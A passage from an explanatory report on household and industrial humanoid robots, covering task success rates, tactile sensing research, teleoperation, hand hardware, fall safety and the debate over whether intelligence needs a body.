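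All of these numbers come from Figure itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent reviewers have not checked them. They are more credible than a demonstration video because the company fixed the rules in advance and counted partial successes as failures, but it still chose the chores. The company also accepts that general humanoid robotics is unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

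A wider range of tasks makes it harder for a developer to favour what its robot already does well. *Wall-OSS-0.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company X Square, covers 17 tasks that the model attempted after pretraining alone. The model made 100% progress at sorting blocks, 86% at stacking rings and 82% at tightening a rope, which the researchers had kept out of its training. A later model, WALL-OSS-1.0, had a reported score of 55.1% in November 2026 over 312 tasks chosen by evaluators. This score is not comparable with Helix 2.5's 56%, which covers three chores for which Figure had specially trained its robot.

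In a review of robot manipulation, Epoch AI warns against assuming that a skill will transfer to new settings unless a developer has shown that it does. Most demonstrations still involve a robot fine-tuned for one task in one place. Epoch AI also finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but considers this a smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day and people don't mind if it works slowly while they are out.

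### From 56% to 99%

A success rate of 56% may sound as though the robot can hardly do the job, but tidying a room involves many separate actions. Suppose the rate for tidying alone is also 56%, there are 14 toys, and an error with one toy does not affect the others. If p is the chance of putting away any one toy, then

p¹⁴ = 0.56, so p = 0.56^(1/14) ≈ 0.96.

The robot would put away about 96% of the toys, and that would be its score on a measure that gives credit for progress, such as the one in *Wall-OSS-0.5*. Figure counts the same performance as 56%.

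A family that used the robot every day would find the job unfinished about three times a week. To succeed 99% of the time, and so leave the job unfinished only about once every 100 days, the robot would have to put away each toy 99.93% of the time.

| Success at the whole task | Success with each toy | Errors per 10,000 toys |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 95.9% | 406 |
| 80% | 98.4% | 158 |
| 90% | 99.25% | 75 |
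| 99% | 99.93% | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.993% | 0.7 |

Going from 56% to 99% therefore means making about 57 times fewer errors, while getting to 80% takes only about 2.6 times fewer. The success rate can rise quickly at first even if the last few percentage points take years.

An error does not count as a failure if the robot corrects it. The robot could reach 99% without making fewer errors if it noticed and corrected about 98% of those that now spoil its attempts. One way to correct an error is to try again. If the robot had a second try at each toy, with the same 96% chance of success, it would fail with a toy only when both tries failed, or about 0.16% of the time. Its success rate for the whole task would rise from 56% to about 98%.

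That estimate is too optimistic for Helix 2.5, which already retries after mistakes. Infobae reports that the robot steps back, changes its stance or walks round the bed to fix a bad fold. The 56% figure already includes those corrections, so the remaining errors are probably ones the robot does not notice or cannot fix within the time limit.

Second tries also help less when the same cause makes both fail. In an extreme case, the robot might handle every toy perfectly, except that in 44% of attempts one has rolled under the sofa, out of reach. It would still succeed 56% of the time, but trying again would not help, while a longer arm would fix every failure. Second tries would not have fixed many of GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks either. To know which kind of improvement a robot needs, its makers have to record why each attempt failed as well as how many did.

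Errors also vary in how much harm they do. On the assumptions above, the robot leaves an average of about half a toy on the floor, which many parents would accept. But a robot that carries hot soup to the table has to get it right the first time, because it can't undo spilling the soup on someone.

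## The sense of touch in people and robots

A robot cannot correct a mistake it does not notice, and many mistakes happen where no camera can see them, such as between a fingertip and a jar lid. People notice these mistakes by touch. Most robots handle objects almost entirely by sight, and researchers disagree about how close to human dexterity they can get that way.

### Touch in the human hand

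The hairless skin of the hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond when something presses, stretches or shakes the skin. About 1,000 of them are in each fingertip. Brooks takes these figures from a review of early work by Roland Johansson, a neuroscientist at Umeå University in Sweden. There are four main types:

| Nerve ending | What it detects | Under steady pressure | Area it covers |
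|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Gentle indentation, and so shape and texture | Keeps signalling | Small |
| Meissner | Faint vibrations as an object starts to slip | Soon stops | Small |
| Pacinian | Fast vibrations, even from some distance away | Soon stops | Large |
| Ruffini | Stretching of the skin | Keeps signalling | Large |

When someone lifts a wet glass, the Merkel endings detect its shape and the pressure of the grip. If the glass starts to slide, the Meissner endings respond to the first tiny slips, and the grip tightens before the glass falls.

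Muscles and tendons have sensors too. Muscle spindles detect a muscle's length and when it stretches. Golgi tendon organs detect tension, which shows how much force the muscle is applying. These sensors help a person judge how heavy a pan is or how hard they are scrubbing it.

Johansson's laboratory filmed a woman taking a match out of a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. The researchers then anaesthetised her fingertips and asked her to do it again. She could still see the match and feel forces through the rest of her hand, but she failed several times to get a match out of the box, could not pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lit it, taking about four times as long.

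This demonstration involved only one person, so the exact ratio means little. It also does not show how well someone could learn to light a match without feeling in the fingertips, because the woman had years of practice with normal fingertips and almost none with numb ones.

### Brooks's argument about learning from video

In 2025 Brooks used this demonstration to argue against training humanoid robots on video of people doing chores, as Figure and Tesla planned to do. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

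1. Deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw signals into a suitable form.
2. Engineers cannot yet do this for touch, because people have never developed ways to record it, store it and replay it.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch and force, which video does not record.
4. So robots will not become dexterous by learning from video.

The first premise is a fair description of the history. Speech software typically cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures how loud each slice is at different pitches. Some of these methods came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Image software arranges the numbers from a camera in a grid, and many image networks apply the same weights at every position, so they can recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Language models receive text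 already split into words and word fragments.

But this history shows only that the preparation helped. Engineers have since trained speech networks directly on the sound wave, and image networks that do not apply the same small filters across the picture. A network might likewise learn its own features from raw touch signals. In a 2019 essay to which Brooks replied, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more generally that building human knowledge into a system tends to get in the way of general methods that improve with more computing power. But learning from raw signals usually takes a lot of data, and touch data were scarce.

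The second premise has weakened since Brooks wrote. He acknowledged some promising university work, including a glove from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers while its sensors record what they touch. Several groups have since recorded hundreds or thousands of hours of touch. *TouchScale* (2026), for example, describes 500 hours of human vision and touch recordings that improved a robot's performance on four tasks.

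Nobody can yet play a recording of touch back to another person's fingers, so researchers have to judge their recordings by whether robots trained on them do better. Telephone engineers could test a compressed signal more directly, by asking a listener whether they understood it.

The third premise is true of the forces themselves. A camera can sometimes show their effects, as with the bread in the Robot Olympics, but the hand often hides the point of contact. Experiments are needed to determine whether robots can do without this information.

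### How robots measure touch

Robots mainly use three kinds of touch sensor. In the first, a tiny camera inside the fingertip films the back of a soft gel pad, and software works out how far each part of the pad has moved. In the second, a soft skin changes a magnetic field as it bends, and small magnetic sensors measure the change. The third is a grid of material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure.

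Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, used all three:

| Sensor | Example | Points per fingertip | Reading at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera behind gel | Sharpa Wave robot hand | 57,600 (240 × 240) | How far the surface has moved |
| Magnetic | XHand1 robot hand | 120 | Pressure and sideways force |
| Pressure-sensitive grid | Fabric gloves | 9 or 16 | Pressure |

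The gel sensor has far more measuring points than a human fingertip has receptors, but it takes only 30 readings a second. It therefore cannot follow vibrations faster than 15 cycles a second, while human Pacinian endings are most sensitive at a few hundred cycles a second. A robot with this sensor can detect a shape in fine detail and still miss the fast vibrations that occur when an object starts to slip.

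Touch sensors are also hard to make durable, because the soft surface that has to deform rubs against every object the robot handles. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor distortion and calibration drift among the main obstacles to using touch. When calibration drifts, the same force no longer gives the same reading, so a policy trained on one hand may respond wrongly to readings from another hand of the same model.

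The different kinds of sensor also produce incompatible data. A network designed to take 57,600 surface movements as input cannot take 16 pressures instead, so recordings from a glove cannot automatically be combined with recordings from a robot hand. Han and colleagues at the company Robbyant deal with this by placing every measuring point on a standard model of a fingertip and dividing each reading by the sensor's range. The network then receives a position on a finger and a strength, whichever sensor is used.

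The LingBot-Touch model learned from about 5,000 hours of recordings, two-thirds of them from people wearing touch-sensitive gloves. Nobody labelled the forces or contacts. During training, the researchers hid 80% of the measuring points and had the network predict a summary of what was happening there. The trained network turns touch readings into features that a robot's policy can use.

With only a few hundred hours of data from one kind of sensor, adding recordings from the others improved the results on seven of eight measures. But 1,000 hours from a single kind usually beat a 1,000-hour mixture, especially at locating a contact. The average error for a gel sensor was 0.34 millimetres after training on its own data and 0.68 after training on the mixture. Forces seem to carry over between sensors better than exact positions do.

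### Why adding touch can make a robot worse

Adding touch sensing to an existing robot policy does not reliably improve it. Niu and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on 12 tasks that depend on contact, such as opening a padlock and squeezing out toothpaste. It scored 17% on average, but only 6% when they gave it force readings from all ten fingertips.

Han and colleagues tested four policies on 26 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. They compared each policy without touch, with the raw signal, and with the features from LingBot-Touch:

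| Policy | No touch | Raw touch | LingBot-Touch features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 55% | 70% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48% | 57% | 73% |
| T-Rex | 45% | 57% | 69% |

Raw touch raised all four averages, but it lowered the score in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy. For example, it cut LingBot-VLA's score at moving an egg from 65% to 29%. With the learned features, LingBot-VLA scored 66%, so even the best form of touch did not help much on that task.

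The two groups got different results for π0.5 with raw touch data, perhaps because they added it differently. Niu and colleagues supplied only the forces at a single instant and trained on about 100 demonstrations per task, while Han and colleagues used at least 200.

In both cases the policy had few examples from which to learn what the readings meant. A touch sensor produces a long list of numbers, most of which are usually close to zero. Suppose one thumb sensor happened to read slightly high in the recordings where the egg was on the left. The policy might learn to reach left whenever that reading is high, and then miss the egg when the sensor drifts.

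With more practice, networks can learn useful features from the raw signal. Han and colleagues also trained policies by trial and error in simulation, where they can practice many times. Across 12 tasks, such as spinning a pen, the average success rate was 21% without touch and 39% with raw touch. A small network that learned its own touch features during this training reached 46%, and LingBot-Touch reached 69%.

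These results partly support Brooks's first premise. LingBot-Touch depends on an engineered input stage, the standard fingertip, which plays much the same role as the grid in image software. But the engineers did not have to understand human touch to build it, and nothing in its design imitates Merkel or Meissner endings. They specified where each reading came from and how strong it was, and the network learned the rest.

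### Why predicting touch helps

Niu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming*, found a different way to use touch. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Texas at Arlington and Bosch, trained a humanoid's policy to predict what its hands would feel as well as how they should move. They call the policy HTD. Its training reduces a combined error:

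total error = movement error + a × force error + b × touch error.

The movement error is the difference between the policy's movements and those of a human operator. The force and touch errors are the differences between the policy's predictions and what the robot's hands measured over the next moments of the recording. The weights a and b set how much these two errors count.

The humanoid attempted five tasks: fitting a T-shaped block into a base with 3.5 millimetres to spare, putting a book on a shelf, folding a towel, scooping cat litter and carrying two cups of tea. It had an hour or less of demonstrations for each and made 20 attempts. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard imitation policy called ACT, with and without touch. HTD's average success rate was about 63%, compared with about 33% for the better ACT version on each task.

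In further tests, the researchers removed parts of HTD. Using touch only as an input helped with the towel but not with the block, and slightly lowered the average success rate. Having the policy also predict touch improved performance on both tasks, provided that it predicted a summary of the readings. Predicting summaries gave an average success rate 30% higher, in relative terms, than predicting the raw readings.

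Predicting touch probably helps because it trains the network to keep track of contact. When touch is only an input, the network is trained only to copy the operator's movements. It can often do that from the camera images, so it may ignore touch or learn coincidental links between touch and movement. If it also has to predict the force on a finger, it has to estimate when the finger will reach the towel and how hard it will press. The same part of the network helps choose the movements, so what it learns about contact can improve them.

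Raw touch readings are a poor prediction target because so many of them are zero. Each of the humanoid's hands has 1,062 touch readings. If 50 of them register contact, a network that predicts zero everywhere is right about the other 1,012, or 95%, without learning anything about the towel. A summary describes the pattern of contact in fewer numbers and leaves out many of the zeros. Han and colleagues found the same problem in their own comparison, where a network trained to reproduce raw readings got worse on four of five tests when they gave it more data.

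Unlike the brain's predictions, HTD's play no part while the robot is working. They are only a training exercise.

Only part of the 30-point gain came from touch. In the tea task, ACT often picked up both cups but then failed to turn and walk properly. HTD has a separate output for walking, which the researchers think explains much of its advantage on this task.

Training on touch recordings can help a robot that has no touch input. *Spark-0* (2026) compares two policies pretrained on the same 1,000 hours of video, one of them also on the matching touch recordings. On a set of humanoid tasks where neither policy received touch input, the one trained with touch succeeded 72% of the time and the other 52%. On a separate set of simulated tasks, the touch recordings made almost no difference. The first result suggests that some of what people learn by touch, such as when a grip is secure, has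 visible signs that a network can learn to recognise.

### How far video goes

The T-Rex experiments come closest to testing Brooks's conclusion. Niu and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nvidia, pretrained their policy on 22,889 hours of first-person video paired with hand positions. They then trained it on 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch and covered more than 200 objects and 22 basic movements, such as pressing, sliding and wiping, before fine-tuning it on about 100 demonstrations of each task.

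They repeated the training on six tasks with one or both of the first two stages left out:

| | Without the 100 hours of robot recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Without human video | 18% | 34% |
| With human video | 45% | 65% |

Human video alone raised the score by 27 points, compared with 16 from robot recordings alone. A robot can therefore learn a great deal about using its hands from video, even though video does not record forces, but video was not enough. When the researchers removed touch from the full system, the average score fell from 65% to 42%, with drops on all six tasks.

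Across all 12 tasks, T-Rex scored 65%. EgoScale, the best of the other policies, scored 35%. It had similar pretraining on human video but lacked both touch and the 100 hours of robot recordings, so the 30-point gap overstates the value of touch. The 23-point drop from removing touch is the better estimate.

T-Rex also responds faster to touch than to sight. A slow part of the network uses the camera images to work out a rough sequence of 16 movements. A faster part then finishes the sequence using the latest touch readings, and repeats this after every four movements. When both parts ran at the slower rate, the average fell to 60%. Brooks had argued that robots were learning the wrong thing, because a policy turns sensor readings directly into actions, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. T-Rex's design is a small step toward that way of acting.

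In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of touch from that of extra data. They started from π0.5 and trained it on about 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 kinds of touch sensor. On four simulated tasks, such as pulling out a key, the original π0.5 succeeded 31.5% of the time. Training it further on the same robot recordings, without touch, raised this to 44%. FTP-1, with touch, reached 59.5%. A little over half of the improvement therefore depended on touch, although FTP-1 also learned from recordings of people that the version without touch did not have.

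On real robots with sensors from the training data, FTP-1 had an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with about 45% for π0.5 without touch. The researchers then sent the model to two laboratories whose sensors were not in that data. It succeeded in 47% of attempts there, compared with 15% for π0.5, though the laboratories still had to train a new input stage for each sensor, using 50 to 100 demonstrations of each task. A version of FTP-1 that was not trained on the 3,000 hours of touch data also succeeded in 15% of attempts, so the robot needed that training as well as a sensor.

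Sharpa, which makes touch-sensitive robot hands, helped write *FTP-1*, and Robbyant tested its own model. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that touch is useful. But all three projects found that a policy with enough touch training does better than one without touch, and that raw touch signals can make a policy perform worse.

The experiments support a narrower claim than Brooks's. Robots that learn only from video will probably stay clumsy at tasks that depend on contact, but video can provide much of the skill if they also learn from touch. The makers of humanoids can add touch sensors and recordings to what they already do, so Brooks's argument does not show that their approach must fail.

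### Which tasks need touch

Some tasks need very little touch. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 lifted a bottle 97% of the time and a can 72% of the time without using touch. FTP-1 did no better, with 97% and 65%.

LingBot-VLA's scores on the Sharpa hand vary widely from task to task. Some, such as 28.75% from 20 attempts, must include partial credit.

| Task | No touch | Raw touch | LingBot-Touch features |
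|---|---|---|---|
| Separating stacked cups | 95% | 70% | 97.5% |
| Twisting off a cap | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Wiping a plate | 74% | 81% | 83% |
| Pulling a spray trigger | 42.5% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Sorting mahjong tiles by feel | 28.75% | 5% | 56.25% |
| Turning a single page | 23.75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Refilling a pillbox | 22.5% | 25% | 31.25% |
| Closing a zipper | 11% | 16% | 55% |

Touch generally helps most when a task depends on something a camera cannot see. A camera can show that a plate still has a stain, but not whether a zipper's slider has caught or a finger has pulled a trigger far enough. Han and colleagues found that robots with a sense of touch adjusted their grip and timing at these points instead of repeating the recorded movement.

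Partial credit can hide how badly a robot does at the difficult step. In the T-Rex padlock test, a robot earned 20% for picking up the key, 10% for picking up the padlock, 40% for inserting the key and 30% for opening the lock. Without touch, the average was 23%, less than the 30% for picking up both objects. With touch, it was 47%, so the robot must have inserted the key at least some of the time.

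The robot in the Robot Olympics used a key while relying on cameras alone, so touch is not strictly necessary for that task. Its simple grippers hide less of the key than five fingers do. A clear view can make up for some missing touch, as it did when the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match by watching closely.

Touch does not solve every problem. With it, T-Rex still scored only 35% at screwing in a light bulb and 41% at refilling a pillbox, which requires pressing a button with one finger, flipping up the lid with the thumb, dropping in a small ball and pressing the lid shut. Limited sensing may be part of the problem, since LingBot-Touch learned mainly from fingertips and the hands in the T-Rex tests had no dense touch sensing in the palm. But a robot can also feel exactly where the button is and still be unable to move its finger precisely enough to press it.

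## Robot hands and bodies as a limit

When a robot can locate a button but cannot press it, either its finger is not good enough or its software moves the finger badly. The cause affects how fast robots can improve, because a company can send new software to all its robots in a day, but engineers have to design, test and manufacture a new hand. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* argues that the hardware is adequate and that robots lack the physical intuition people gain from experience. Brooks thinks the hands and legs are also inadequate.

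### The teleoperation test

One way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software is to have a person steer it by remote control. If the person can do the task, the robot's joints and motors are good enough for it, and only the software is missing. If the person fails, the usual conclusion is that better software alone will not help.

Household robots passed versions of this test long ago. Stanford's PR1 ran by remote control while its designers were still writing the software. According to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*, they based its strength on everyday objects such as frying pans and jugs of milk, and each arm could hold about 12 pounds (5.4 kg). Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of the robot unloading a dishwasher and cleaning up a room.

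Its successor, the PR2, was very slow when it acted on its own. KAZU (2012) reports that in 2010 a PR2 took almost half an hour to fold one towel, and that a year later the researchers had cut this to under six minutes. Another time, its handlers gave up after the robot had spent 40 minutes trying to get a bottle of juice out of a refrigerator.

On an easy task, software can now control a robot about as well as a human operator can. In *Teleopit* (2026), people steered a humanoid to pick up a bottle and put it in a box, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Of two policies trained on recordings of those 96 successes, one succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19 of 20.

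A robot can pass the test even if some of its hardware is inadequate. An operator standing beside the robot can use their own eyes, so the robot's cameras may still be too poor for software to do the same job. A few successful attempts also don't show that the hand would survive a year of work or that the software is nearly ready. IEEE Spectrum warns that people who mistake a steered robot for an autonomous one misjudge the state of the technology.

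### When the operator fails

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the method of controlling the hand may be at fault. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people control a five-fingered Sharpa Wave hand in seven tasks, such as turning a block within the hand and using a screwdriver. Two of the methods they tried copied the operator's finger movements, and a third used an earlier kind of learned controller. Average success rates for these three methods ranged from 0% to 6%, which would normally suggest that the hand was inadequate.

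The researchers then changed only the software between the operator and the hand. The operator's movements now set targets for the robot's fingertips and for the object, and a learned controller moved the fingers to reach them. The controller was trained in simulation, where the researchers sometimes froze joints at their previous command so that it would learn to handle an imperfect hand. The average success rate rose to 75%.

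Li and colleagues also used recordings from the new system to train policies that worked without an operator:

| Task | Earlier teleoperation methods | Teleoperation with the new controller | No operator (shortened task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| Hammer | 0% | 67% | 73% |
| Brush | 0% | 73% | 40% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers left out the final steps of putting things back, but it shows where the autonomous policies had trouble. With the brush, the robot failed to pick up the thin handle in eight of 15 attempts. It picked it up in the other seven and finished the job in six of them. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the camera images, which made it hard to place the fingers precisely.

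This result contradicts the second half of the teleoperation test, because the operators failed and better software alone fixed the problem. The solution is still narrow, since each object needs its own controller, trained on about 50 minutes of recorded human movement, and the system relies on motion-capture cameras.

### What makes steering difficult

Most operators work with several handicaps. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Humanoid Loco-manipulation through Human Teleoperation* (2023), a humanoid's hands were off target by an average of 8 centimetres and 22 degrees, partly because they lagged behind the operator's movements. *RoboCopilot* (2025) points out that joysticks and virtual-reality controllers hide the limits of the robot's joints and do not let the operator feel forces.

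These handicaps slow operators down even when they succeed. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people took about 7 seconds to pick up a pen without teleoperation and 31 seconds with the best teleoperation method. They succeeded in all 40 attempts both ways, so the success rate does not show the difference.

Operators also usually lack touch, like the woman who tried to light a match with numb fingertips. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) restored some of it by putting a touch sensor on a robot finger and a small pad under the operator's fingertip. The pad has 32 tiny domes that inflate to reproduce the pattern of contact.

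Twelve people used this system to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, without looking. When the pad was off, they often overshot and turned back, and some pressed in different places until the right button went down. With all 32 domes working, they overshot less and moved more as they did with a bare finger. A copy of π0.5 trained on demonstrations recorded with the pad also succeeded more often and worked faster than a copy trained on demonstrations recorded without it. Robots trained by teleoperation may therefore be clumsy partly because their operators could not feel what the robot was touching.

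Another way round the problem is to record people using their own hands and convert the movements for the robot. In *TouchBridge* (2026), policies trained on such recordings succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations.

Software can also control a robot better than a human operator. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Physical Intelligence used to let robots practise the hardest few seconds of a task by trial and error. One task was plugging in an Ethernet cable. The original policy often approached the socket, backed away and tried again. After practice, with the same hardware, the robot pushed the plug in smoothly, and if it caught, wiggled it while pressing. Half of the practised insertions were faster than any of the expert operators' demonstrations, though the company ran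 this test itself.

In *SLIM* (2025), a learned policy also beat human operators at steering a four-legged robot with an arm. The operators sometimes twisted the arm until its camera was upside down, or triggered the robot's protection against excessive current. The learned policy ran smoothly on the same machine, which suggests that the motors were strong enough. *SAPS* (2026) combined human and learned control on a real robot, and the combination succeeded more often than either did alone.

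If a robot completes a task under the control of a person, a policy or both, its hardware can do at least that much. A failure shows a hardware limit only if there is some other reason to blame the hardware, as when Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit in a shirt sleeve.

### Comparing hands

The best robot hands now have about as many joints as human ones. A human hand can make 20-odd independent movements, depending on how one counts. The Sharpa Wave has 22 powered joints and the four-fingered LEAP Hand has 16. With Li and colleagues' controller, the LEAP Hand turned a cylinder successfully in 60% of attempts and a block in 73%, compared with 80% for the Sharpa Wave on both. The difference is modest for a hand with one fewer finger, and each figure comes from only 15 attempts.

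Jointed hands can also be cheap. *Bimanual Dexterity for Complex Tasks* (2024) lists a pair of LEAP Hands at $5,000. Operators used them for tasks such as pouring, scooping, hammering and drilling. But many tasks don't need jointed hands. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) describes ALOHA, a teleoperation system for delicate two-handed work that uses simple two-finger grippers. The whole system cost less than $20,000.

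It is hard to build a robot hand that is as strong, fast and light as a human hand. Many adults can squeeze with a force of 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30 kg load, using a hand that weighs around half a kilogram. The hand is light because most of the muscles that close the fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. Robot designers can copy this arrangement with cables, which stretch and wear, or put small motors in the hand itself.

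A small motor has to trade force for speed, because

power = force × speed.

If a motor delivers 5 watts at the fingertip, the finger can press with 50 newtons while moving at 10 centimetres per second, or with 10 newtons at 50 centimetres per second. Gears let the designer trade force for speed, but they cannot increase both. A bigger motor can, but it makes the hand heavier for the arm to carry.

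Durability is another problem. Suppose each powered joint fails at random about once in ten years of use. A gripper with one powered joint would run for ten years on average before its first failure, but a hand with 22 would run for about five and a half months. Human hands also have many moving parts, but their skin and tendons repair themselves.

### Why factories use grippers and suction cups

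Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The standard robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. A factory that handles one kind of part can choose a gripper that fits that part, so it has little use for a hand that can hold anything.

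The other common choice is the suction cup, which often gets its vacuum from compressed air and needs no moving fingers. Its maximum pull is the difference in air pressure multiplied by the area of the cup. A cup 4 centimetres across has an area of about 0.00126 square metres, so with half of normal air pressure removed it can pull with

50,000 × 0.00126 ≈ 63 newtons,

enough to hold about 6 kg, before any safety margin. It works on a smooth box but not on a sponge, because air leaks through the sponge.

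Companies have also changed the objects to suit the robots. According to Brooks, soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, and the packages are now easier to pick up by suction than by any other method. This weakens the business case for humanoids, which is that they can do a job without anyone changing how it is set up. A warehouse that can change its packaging may never need a robot with fingers, but a home robot has to handle whatever the family owns.

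Brooks also wrote in 2025 that no human-like robot hand had shown much general dexterity. Li and colleagues' results weaken that claim, since their robot hand used a hammer, a screwdriver and a brush. But the hand needed a separate controller for each object, which supports his complaint that such demonstrations don't generalise. The experiments also did not test how long the hand would last in use.

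### The danger of a falling robot

A robot that works in a home also has to be safe to stand beside. Brooks argues that small humanoids give a misleading impression of safety, because danger grows much faster than height. Making a robot s times as large in every direction multiplies its mass by s³. He concludes that the energy involved is also multiplied by s³, so a robot 50% larger has 3.375 times the energy and one twice as large has eight times.

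For a fall, these figures are too low. The energy released is

E = m × g × h,

where m is the robot's mass, g is the strength of gravity and h is how far its centre of mass drops. Both the mass and the drop grow with size, so the energy grows by s⁴. That makes it about five times as great for a robot 50% larger and 16 times for one twice as large. A 10 kg robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre releases about 49 joules. The doubled version weighs 80 kg, drops a metre and releases about 785. Brooks's s³ is correct for a leg swinging at the same speed, because the energy of movement depends on mass and speed.

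Making a robot s times larger in every dimension multiplies its weight by s³ but the strength of its legs by only s², because their strength grows with their cross-section. A larger robot may therefore need legs that are thicker for its size, although real robots are not exact enlargements of smaller ones and a designer can save weight with lighter materials.

Brooks argues that a falling humanoid robot is more dangerous than a falling adult, though both are heavy. People have soft, springy bodies and store energy in their tendons as they walk, he says, while present humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to keep their balance. If a robot starts to tip, the motors put in a lot of energy to steady it. If it falls anyway, its metal legs can swing freely and hit someone. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

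A commenter on Brooks's post, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that motors can now imitate springs. The commenter considered 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry. Brooks was unconvinced, and pointed out that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, which don't fall over when the power fails. He expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels.

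### What is at work now

Factories were using about five million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots were for handling goods and tending machines, and 16% for welding and soldering.

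These robots are strong, fast and durable, but most follow fixed routines. A welding robot can repeat the same path all day because the factory delivers each car body to the same place. A robot with general skill could cope when a part is crooked, or do a different job the next day.

Humanoids are still rare. The federation counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Buyers wanted many of them for collecting training data, and carmakers that test humanoids typically use fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 forecast may include kinds of humanoid that the federation's figure leaves out, so even if it proves right, the increase from 2025 could be smaller than the thirteenfold rise the two figures imply.

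During a ten-month pilot in 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robot, Figure 02, had the narrow job of placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. But 1,250 hours is only 52 days of continuous running, which is too short to show that the robot can last for years. BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions, so the pilot did not test whether people could safely work next to the robot.

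Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work without a break. UBTECH's Walker S2, which carries loads on production lines, can change its own battery, so it can keep working when one runs low.

The Californian company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It planned to begin deliveries in the United States in 2026. NEO has basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder chores. If the expert can steer NEO through a chore that its software cannot do, the hardware is good enough for that chore. But at $20 an hour, one hour of expert help a day would cost about $600 a month, more than the subscription.

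## Whether intelligence needs a body

Robot hands may take many years to match human ones, but that would not delay computer-only general AI unless a system needs a body to learn to think well. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists argued that it does long before language models existed, but their arguments support several different claims.

### Four claims about bodies and thinking

1. A body helps a system learn.
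2. Some concepts need bodily experience.
3. Thinking partly consists of bodily activity.
4. No system without a body can be generally intelligent.

People often treat evidence that a body helps a system learn as evidence that the system needs one. Yiannis Aloimonos, a computer scientist who contributed to the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, builds robots that can decide to go through a doorway without knowing its size in metres. They judge space by their own movements, much as a person can touch a nearby cup without knowing how far away it is. This is good evidence that a body helps a system learn about space, but it does not show that a body is the only way to learn, since a robot could also measure the doorway.

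Even if some concepts require bodily experience, that would not rule out general intelligence without a body either. Perhaps nobody fully understands "itchy" without having itched, but a mind that had never itched could still do algebra and tax law. Similarly, an obstetrician who has never given birth can be excellent at the job.

The claim about bodily activity matches some everyday examples, such as counting on fingers or turning a jigsaw piece to see whether it fits. Aloimonos adds that brain areas for movement and vision become active when people understand language. These are facts about how people think, but a machine might do the same work differently, as a calculator adds without fingers. Activity in the brain's movement areas is also not the same as moving the body.

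Only the last claim would rule out general AI without a body. The first could still delay it if learning without a body required very large resources.

### Rules, symbols, robots and metaphors

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs followed explicit rules. He argued that skilled people mostly act without following rules. An experienced driver sees that the car ahead is about to brake and slows down, without recalling a rule about safe distances. Dreyfus later called this skilful coping. He thought rules could not replace it, because every rule needs another rule to determine when it applies. "Keep a two-second gap" does not work in a traffic jam, and a rule for traffic jams needs an exception for ambulances. Dreyfus thought people avoid this endless list because their bodies, needs and culture give them a sense of what matters in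 a situation.

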